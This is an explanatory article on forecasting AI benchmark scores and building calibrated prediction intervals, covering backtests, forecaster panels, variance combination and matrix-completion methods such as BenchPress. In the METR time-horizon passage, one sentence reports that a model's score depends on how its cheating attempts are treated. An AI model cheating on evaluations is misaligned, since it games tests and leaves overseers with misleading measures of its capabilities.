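In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict the best benchmark scores that any model would reach by January 2026. They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability with a straight line, then converted that into a score. The general measure was either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component, a single number that captures most of the variation across benchmarks.

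To backtest the routes, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route on the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models in each group, over six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute (percentage points) | Starting from release date (percentage points) |
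|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better predictions than compute with either intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. For their forecasts, they used the second-best method, which goes from release date through Chatbot Arena rating, because nearly every leading model has a rating and many lack the benchmark scores required for the best method.

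They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best agent that anyone would build. The choice of agent can make a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. They made only the simple-agent forecast for RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which records the best scores at the end of 2025.

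| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The RE-Bench comparison is rough because the result covers only five of the seven tasks and the forecast assumed little effort to get the model's best performance. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their predictions too low. That fits two of the three misses, but it doesn't explain why the score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which reasoning should help, was below the forecast.

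The forecast included no intervals for these scores. If its errors were normally distributed, the backtest error of 9.5 points would have given 90% intervals of about ±16 points. The actual score on SWE-bench Verified would have fallen inside its interval, the Cybench score just outside, and the RE-Bench score, after adjusting for its different scale, well outside. These intervals would probably have been too narrow, because some of the backtest windows were only two months long, while the forecast looked eleven months ahead at different kinds of benchmark.

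They did give 95% intervals for the dates on which scores would pass a threshold, by refitting the curves to 10,000 resampled datasets. The central date for SWE-bench Verified reaching 90% was March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, while no earlier model in Donahue's data had exceeded 81%. The central date for RE-Bench reaching expert level was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model had reached that level by the end of 2025, a year ahead of the central date.

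Both intervals appear to have contained the actual date, but one was nearly two years wide and the other nearly eight. A method whose intervals contained the actual date only half the time would still be right both times in a quarter of cases. The Cybench interval is a harder test because its range for reaching a score of 90% started in April 2026, and the best score was already 82% four months earlier.

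### Panels of forecasters

The largest set of prediction intervals with known outcomes comes from human forecasters rather than fitted curves. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 volunteers to predict that year's best scores on five benchmarks. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The volunteers could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and roughly four in ten gave a valid one.

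| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Altogether, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly the stated share. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the share for that benchmark may be based on the older figure. The forecasters did worse outside benchmarks. Only 58% of their intervals for the leading companies' revenue contained the actual figure, which was almost double the median forecast.

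The match at 81% is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than 684 independent intervals would be, because all the intervals for a benchmark depend on a single result. If Cybench had ended the year at 65%, most of the intervals that missed its result would have contained it. Treating the five coverage rates as five observations gives a 95% confidence interval for average coverage of roughly 72% to 91%. Even this calculation assumes that the five benchmarks moved independently, but the same new models set the records on several of them.

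Respondents' written reasons help explain the errors. Many thought that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would draw attention to the models' hacking ability. FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on a single announcement. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% in its own tests, up from a previous best of 2%, and the median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it. The highest score o3 got in Epoch's tests was 18.7%. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch's estimate of the highest possible score.

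*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel launched in June 2025 and completed three rounds of questions in the following months, with experts spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Repeated rounds show how forecasts change as new models appear. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Epoch AI cites an earlier study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

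### Which way the misses lean

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so an analyst can't correct them by raising every estimate. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts from the volunteers, Pimpale and colleagues, and the scenario *AI 2027* were all too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the scenario's forecast for the middle of 2025 was 85%, but the best score by then was 74.5%. For Cybench, the volunteers' forecasts and those of Pimpale and colleagues were too low. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues were far too low, and the volunteers were nearly right.

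The errors therefore depend at least as much on the benchmark as on the forecaster. Three forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, but they are closer to one independent error than to three. Raising every estimate would have made all three worse. An interval for a single benchmark score needs to be wide enough to allow for such shared errors, because averaging more forecasts won't remove them.

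Whether a prediction looks too high or too low can also depend on the comparison used. AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's earlier statistical model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory the project had originally published, which contained an error.

The effect of correlation on a small record is easy to calculate. If n misses have a standard deviation s and each pair has a correlation ρ, then

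standard error of the average miss = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

Suppose the estimator in the invented example underestimated its last five models by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If the misses are independent, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the average is 1.7 standard errors from zero. If the correlation between misses, ρ, is 0.5, perhaps because all five models came out in the same year, the standard error is 3.0 points, and the average is only one standard error from zero. The analyst has reason to widen the interval but little reason to shift it. Five cases are also too few to estimate ρ, so the analyst has to use judgement to choose its value.

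Waiting for more results may not help if the tests can't produce them. In January 2026, a forecaster gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 60% range from 15 to about 40 hours. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the same forecaster, by then working at METR, called the software forecasts much too conservative. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6, in February, was just below the range, but a correction in March lowered it to 12 hours. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is either below the range or above it, depending on how METR treats the model's cheating attempts. When METR's staff made forecasts about the same measure in late 2025, they gave, on average, about a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer.

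## Combining the sources into one interval

A new model is often unfamiliar in several ways. It may be larger than every reference model, its developer may not have published its compute, and its name may cover more than one version. An analyst can assign a variance to each source of uncertainty and add the variances, or can train a second estimator to predict how large the first one's errors will be. Adding variances works before the new model has any scores, while the second estimator needs at least a few.

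### Adding the variances

If the errors from different sources are independent, their variances add:

total variance = variance from distance + variance from unknown compute + variance from identity

In the invented example, the regression formula gives the target at 10^26 operations a standard deviation of 3.9 points, which includes both the scatter of individual models and error in the line. Uncertainty about compute, which is known only to within a factor of 10, contributes a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Suppose the name could also refer to either of two versions, with a 70% chance of the one estimated at 148 and a 30% chance of one that is 8 points stronger. By the mixture calculation, that doubt contributes a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

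The total uncertainty is √(3.9² + 4.9² + 3.7²), or about 7.3 points. With the earlier multiplier of 1.94, the 90% interval is about ±14, compared with ±6.2 for a fully known model at the centre of the data. The possible second version moves the interval's centre from 148 to 150.4, so the interval runs from about 136 to 164.

This sum leaves out the cross term between unknown compute and the line's slope, which adds 2.0 to a variance of 52.6. The table includes that term where compute is unknown.

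| What the analyst finds out | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | ±14.4 |
| Which version the name refers to | ±12.5 |
| The exact compute | ±10.5 |
| Both | ±7.6 |

Finding out the compute would narrow the interval most, because compute is the largest source of uncertainty, contributing 45% of the variance. Halving the uncertainty from a source that contributes only 5% would barely change the interval's width.

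The ±14 interval is probably a little too wide. Its multiplier is 1.94 instead of the normal 1.645 because eight reference models give only a rough estimate of the scatter, but that reason doesn't apply to the compute and identity terms. If the scatter really is 3 points and the other two terms are right, ±14 would contain the index about 94% of the time, and ±12 would be enough for 90%. The wider interval is still reasonable because the compute range and the 70% are judgements that could be wrong.

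### When the sources overlap

Errors from two sources can be correlated, and the variance of their sum then has an extra term:

variance = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂

A positive correlation ρ widens the interval and a negative one narrows it. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of sources, the example's interval grows from ±14 to about ±20. With perfect correlation, the three half-widths add up to ±24. If only compute and identity are correlated, at −0.5, the interval shrinks from ±14 to about ±11.

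The uncertainties about compute and identity could easily overlap. On the invented line, a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, which is also the gap between the two versions, so the stronger version may be stronger only because it used ten times the compute. If the reports behind the compute estimate didn't distinguish between the versions, the factor-of-10 range already includes much of the difference between them. If the analyst could estimate each version's compute to within a factor of 3, the variances would be 15.5 for distance, 5.4 for compute and 13.4 for identity, and the interval would be ±11.4.

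Simulation handles such overlaps without a formula:

1. Draw one of the candidate versions according to its probability.
2. Draw a value for its compute from the range that applies to that version.
3. Draw a plausible height and slope for the line, and read off the index.
4. Add a random amount for the scatter of individual models.

After thousands of repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the interval's limits. The draws include the cross term automatically. The interval can be lopsided if the candidates are far apart.

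The scatter term also includes measurement error, because errors in the reference models' indices contribute to the 3 points by which those models miss the line. A separate term for the measurement error in a typical published index would count it twice. An extra term is justified only if the target's index will be harder to measure than the reference models' indices, as it would be for a model near the ceiling of the available tests.

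A known bias, such as the effect of selective publication, shifts the centre of the interval. Only uncertainty about the size of the bias adds to the total variance.

### Past errors should rescale the total

Prediction errors for past models already reflect distance, unknown compute and uncertain identity if those models were as far from their reference models, as poorly documented and as ambiguously named as the target. Comparing the total uncertainty with these errors shows whether it is the right size. The errors should not be added to the total as a fourth term, because that would count the same uncertainty twice.

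The comparison divides each past error by the total standard deviation the sum would have given at the time. If the 90th percentile of these scaled errors is 2.4, rather than the 1.94 used for the interval, the past intervals should have been 1.24 times as wide (2.4 / 1.94), so the target's interval grows from ±14.1 to ±17.4. Adding the past errors as a separate source would instead give about ±22.

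| Past models the errors come from | Correction | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As distant as the target, with equally uncertain compute and names | Multiply the total by 1.24 | ±17.4 |
| As distant as the target, but with known compute and clear names | Multiply only the distance term by 1.24, then add the others | ±15.1 |

Analysts can easily mistake the kind of record in the second row for the kind in the first. For example, a developer may disclose a model's compute a year after release. A backtest that uses that figure has a smaller error than anyone could have achieved when people wanted the estimate, because it leaves out the error from not knowing the compute.

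A short record also leaves the factor of 1.24 uncertain. With 19 past errors, the rank rule uses the 18th smallest. Even if the formula were right and the errors normally distributed, chance alone would put that scaled error between about 1.2 and 2.3 nine times in ten. A value of 2.4 therefore suggests that the formula's standard deviations are too small, but a value of 2.2 would not.

### Filling in a table of scores

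The learned approach compares many past predictions to find what distinguished the good ones from the bad. The most developed example is BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos use to fill in their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

Once the scores are in log-odds and on a common scale, BenchPress predicts a missing entry as a sum:

predicted value = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + two-factor correction

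The model offset is the average of the model's known scores on that common scale. Suppose a model is 0.8 standard deviations above average on the benchmarks it has taken, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses lowers the prediction for the missing benchmark by 0.3. The model is then predicted to score 0.5 standard deviations above that benchmark's average. If the average is 50% and one standard deviation is 1.2 log-odds units, the predicted score is 65%.

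The correction gives each model and each benchmark two numbers. For a given model and benchmark, it multiplies their first numbers together and their second numbers together, then adds the products. BenchPress finds the numbers by alternating least squares, which means it alternates between solving for the models' numbers with the benchmarks' held fixed and solving for the benchmarks' with the models' held fixed. It penalizes large values to avoid fitting noise, and averages the results from ten random starting points.

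Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Two factors also gave the lowest error when they removed the newest 17 models from the table and predicted each from older models and two thirds of its own scores. One factor tracks general strength, and every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction. The other separates long-context and coding tests from agentic search and competition mathematics.

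The researchers compared 84 combinations of score transformation and prediction method by hiding half of each model's scores and predicting them. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average score. The researchers' updated table from August 2026 has 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores. The scores fill 15% of the table, down from 23%, but the median error fell slightly to 4.43 points.

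### What makes a prediction reliable

Typical prediction errors differ by a factor of about 40 between models in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, some by comparing a characteristic directly with the size of the errors, and others by removing part of the data and checking whether the errors grew.

| Factor | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| Scores that differ widely between models on the target benchmark | Harder |
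| More models with scores on the target benchmark | Easier |
| Another benchmark whose scores closely track the target benchmark's | Easier |
| More known scores for the target model | Easier |
| Another model with a very similar profile of scores | Easier |
| Reference models released close to the target | Easier |
| Target is a reasoning model | Easier |
| Target has high scores overall | Easier |

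All these effects remained after a correction for multiple testing. Removing every other benchmark in the same category left the errors about the same, so a benchmark's subject didn't matter once the scores were available. Removing other models from the same developer also had no clear effect, although the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold on one measure of error. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that a tested relative was valuable, because a similar model from a rival developer can take the relative's place when a model already has many scores of its own.

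A close correlation between two benchmarks can also be an accident of which models were tested on both. GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks, and WideSearch, a search benchmark, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five are leading models, and whichever is strongest overall tends to do best on each. A reliability estimator that counted the two benchmarks as strong neighbours would overestimate how reliable the prediction is.

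Disagreement between methods is another warning sign. Zeng and Papailiopoulos run BenchPress with three strengths of penalty and compare its prediction with those of 12 other methods. If the predictions for a missing score range from 40% to 70%, at least one of them must be off by 15 points or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because methods trained on the same table can all make the same mistake.

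### From risk to an interval

BenchPress's reliability estimator uses both disagreement between methods and the amount of support in the table. It is a small neural network trained on past predictions to estimate the size of the next error, and it outputs a risk score. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk, the median error fell from 4.6 percentage points to 1.8. For the lowest-risk 60%, it was 3.1. Ranking predictions by risk is therefore useful even without an interval, because it shows which benchmarks to run.

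BenchPress converts the risk score into a trust probability by counting past predictions. If 70 of 100 past predictions with a similar risk score were within five points of the actual score, a new prediction has about a 70% chance of being that close. BenchPress smooths these counts so that a higher risk score never gives a higher probability.

For the interval, BenchPress applies the scaled conformal procedure, with the risk score in place of a predicted standard deviation:

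90% half-width = risk × 90th percentile of (past error / past risk)

If that percentile is 2.5, a prediction with a risk of 4 points gets ±10 and one with a risk of 8 gets ±20. The past errors rescale the risk rather than add to it, so nothing is counted twice. Published scores come from different harnesses, which can shift a result by more than five points. The past errors already include those differences, so an analyst shouldn't add another term for an ordinary change of harness.

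The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, a large range for a score out of 100. The 80% intervals are 19.6 points wide and the 95% intervals are 35.4. The 95% interval is therefore 1.81 times as wide as the 80% one, compared with 1.53 times if errors were normally distributed. This means large misses are more common than a normal distribution implies, even after the risk score has allowed for the harder cases. The elaborate estimator changes the width little, since 90% intervals based only on disagreement between methods are 27.4 points wide.

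Zeng and Papailiopoulos report achieved coverage only for 80% intervals, in a separate test on 23 benchmarks. They withheld ten models' scores on each benchmark and varied how many other models' scores on that benchmark they gave BenchPress. They set the interval width for each benchmark using errors on the other benchmarks.

| Other models' scores on the benchmark | Median error (percentage points) | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width (percentage points) |
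|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The coverage is almost exactly right, and the intervals narrow as evidence accumulates, with most of the narrowing achieved by ten scores. But this test only checks whether a width set on one benchmark holds on another. The same models contribute to both the errors that set the width and the errors that check it, so the test doesn't show whether the width holds for a new model. Testing that would require leaving out all of a model's errors when setting the width for that model.

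The main 90% intervals have a similar weakness. About 20,000 test predictions came from only 2,604 scores, so the researchers must have hidden most scores several times. Unless they removed the repeats, the past errors used to build an interval probably include errors on the same score the interval is supposed to predict.

### Does it work for the next leading model?

Differences between the prediction tasks may explain why BenchPress's typical error is small, while Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that regression errors rose almost fivefold when strong models had to be predicted from weak ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated a benchmark score from answers to 50 of its questions, using only weaker models as references. BenchPress usually has comparably strong models in its table and scores from several other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that predicting a stronger model from weaker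 ones alone is outside the problem they set out to solve. They consider the scaling approach of Ruan and colleagues a better match for it, although that approach had a median error of 5.9 points on their table.

Their backtest on 27 new models is closer to the real situation, because BenchPress used only models released earlier. Results for the GPT-5 family show how much a few known scores matter.

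| Target model | Median error with one known score | With five | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

With one known score, BenchPress did far worse on GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, than on its two smaller relatives. GPT-5 seemed to have an advantage, because the dataset dates the smaller models a month earlier, so their scores were probably available when BenchPress predicted it. With five known scores, most of the gap disappeared. This is because the model offset is an average of the known scores. A single score therefore sets the level of the whole row, while five scores from a strong model raise the prediction to roughly the right level even if every reference model is weaker.

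The backtest medians are also too low, because the known scores count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. With ten of them known, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, which is why the reported figure is half a point. A typical model in the backtest has 34 scores. With five known, the reported median falls at about the 41st percentile of the model's real errors, and with ten known, at about the 29th.

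If the errors are roughly normal, excluding the known scores, which count as zero errors, would raise the median error from 9.2 to about 9.5 points with one known score, from 4.8 to about 6 with five, and from 2.6 to about 4.7 with ten. Known scores still help a great deal, but the gain from five to ten is closer to one point than two. The median error of 3.93 for the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend running first also counts known scores as zero errors, and they chose those benchmarks on the same table they used to measure the error.

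The median error also doesn't measure how large the errors above it are. Errors of 6 and 40 points affect the median equally if both are above it. The 90% intervals reflect these larger errors, and their average half-width of 13.5 points is almost three times the median error.

BenchPress is therefore good evidence that a handful of scores can be enough to estimate a new model's performance when similar models are already in the table. It doesn't show that the intervals are right for a model well beyond those in the table, because the backtest on new models measured errors without intervals, and the coverage test used models the method had already seen.

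### Adding outside knowledge

A table of scores has no information about why a new model might differ from the old ones, but the developer's technical report may. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use a language model to bring in that kind of evidence. Their method first makes a statistical prediction from the table and from text about each model and benchmark. GPT-5.1 then compares the target with its relatives and with models of similar strength, and proposes a change:

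final score = statistical prediction + confidence × adjustment

If the statistical prediction is 60%, the proposed adjustment is −8 points and the confidence is 0.5, the final score is 56%. GPT-5.1 assigns the confidence itself and is instructed to favour a higher value when several pieces of evidence agree, when relatives have scores or when the statistical prediction is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 91 models released from January 2025 onward, with 194 older models as references. They hid 95% of the newer models' scores, which left an average of 1.4 scores per model.

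| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Root mean square error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| Matrix factorization on the scores | 8.2 | 12.8 |
| Matrix factorization with text features | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| The same, adjusted by the language model | 5.7 | 8.8 |

Adding the text features reduced the mean error by 1.7 points, and GPT-5.1's adjustments reduced it by another 0.8, so most of the improvement came from better inputs to the statistical model. The headline gain of 14.46% is the full method's improvement over plain matrix factorization on a composite score that subtracts errors from ranking accuracy. The gain is 11.6% over a regression baseline, which scored higher than matrix factorization.

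The standard deviation from the statistical step covers uncertainty in the expected score but not the scatter of actual scores around it, so it gives only a confidence interval. Adding the adjustment moves the centre of the interval, but the standard deviation still describes the unadjusted prediction. An analyst could solve both problems by recording the errors of the adjusted predictions on past models and setting the width from those.

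Past models make a fair test only if the language model hasn't memorised their scores. Wang and colleagues used a version with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, before the test models were released, and removed benchmark results from the text it received. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the models' and benchmarks' names and 4.7 points without them. Real knowledge about the models may explain part of the difference, but so may memorised leaderboards, which would not help with a new model.

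In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) instead use no outside knowledge about the models. They trained a neural network called MatrixFormer on more than a million artificial tables with missing entries. Given a real table, it fills every gap in one pass without further training. For each gap it produces a probability distribution over 5,000 narrow bins, so an analyst can read off an interval of any width.

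Nobody yet knows whether those intervals are reliable, because Saha and colleagues evaluated only the averages of the distributions and left evaluating the full distributions to future work. They used an earlier BenchPress dataset with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and revealed a new model's scores on up to 15 benchmarks that they chose. MatrixFormer's root mean square error was 0.91 standard deviations of a benchmark's scores, against 1.18 for a simpler regression method. They didn't compare MatrixFormer with BenchPress's own method.

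An error of 0.91 standard deviations is poor for a method with that many inputs. It looks much worse than BenchPress's median partly because it is calculated from squared errors, which gives the largest errors most of the weight. A single odd input can also greatly increase the error. In another of their tables, one of the revealed scores was 15 standard deviations above the average on a benchmark with only two reference scores, and the regression method's error in that part of the data rose to 1.41, against 0.72 for MatrixFormer. The table was also sparse, so choosing 15 benchmarks often revealed fewer than 15 scores.

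In some of the artificial tables used to train MatrixFormer, an entry's value affects whether it is missing, as when a developer leaves out a bad result. Even with this training, its error in tests on 42 ordinary datasets rose from 0.86 when entries were missing at random to 1.95 when their own values affected which ones were missing. It still beat the other methods in the second case, but the higher error is a reason not to rely on any of these methods to correct for selective reporting.

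Filled-in scores can also cause double counting. An analyst might use BenchPress or MatrixFormer to predict a new model's missing scores, then fit a capability index to the real and predicted scores together. The predicted scores add no new measurements of that model. If it has five real scores and 128 predicted ones, treating all 133 as independent would give an extremely narrow interval based on only five tests.

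### What to report beside the interval

A reader can't tell from "150 ± 17" what would make it wrong. A fuller report for the invented target, after the correction for past errors, might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 150, with a 90% prediction interval from 133 to 168 |
| Candidates | Earlier version at 148 (70%), later version at 156 (30%) |
| Inputs | No scores; compute assumed to be 10^26, within a factor of 10 |
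| Position | Twice the compute of the largest reference model |
| Share of variance | Compute 45%, distance and scatter 29%, identity 26% |
| Calibration | Widened by a factor of 1.24 after 19 past errors |
| Assumptions | The line continues to 10^26, with no new training method |
| Best next step | 50 questions from a suitable benchmark, for an interval under ±4 |

The report should give the evaluation setting and the edition of the index alongside the estimate, because a refit can change every model's value. The calibration entry should give the number of models, not scores, and whether those models resembled the target. If no past errors are available, the report should state that the 90% comes from a formula and that nobody has checked it.

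Reporting each source's share of the variance takes one extra line and shows where more work would narrow the interval most. Here the developer could narrow it more by publishing one number than an outside analyst could by collecting many more reference models.

If the candidates are listed, a reader who cares about a particular threshold can use the right candidate. With these figures, the chance that the index exceeds 155 is 18% for the earlier version and 55% for the later one.

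The assumptions need their own entry because the variance has no term for them. A new training method could put the whole interval in the wrong place, and widening it by another 24% wouldn't help much.

### When to decline

An estimate can be worth reporting even if its interval is wide. With a range from 133 to 168, a reader can be confident that the target's index is above 125, but can do little better than guess whether it is above 150. For the second question, a direct test would be a better use of time than a more careful calculation.

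Declining to give an interval makes sense when the analyst would have to invent the number that determines it. This happens when nobody can list the models that a name might refer to, or when a model uses a kind of training unlike that of any tested model, since the interval would then depend almost entirely on a guess about the size of the jump. Similarly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress cannot reliably predict a model whose pattern of scores is not close to that of any other model in the table. Extra facts about such a model might help in future, but for now the sensible course is to run the benchmarks.

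Often a weaker claim is still possible, such as an 80% interval when there are few past errors, or a lower bound when the model has scored near the maximum on everything. An estimate can also be explicitly conditional, such as "148 if the training method is similar to that of the reference models", as long as nobody later quotes the number without the condition.

An analyst who declines to give estimates for hard cases should publish how many requests they declined and, once those models have been tested, how far off the withheld estimates would have been. Coverage measured only on the easy cases doesn't show what coverage would be on the hard ones. The highest-confidence fifth of BenchPress's predictions has a small median error partly because the difficult predictions are in the other four fifths, and the difficult ones are likely to include predictions for new leading models.
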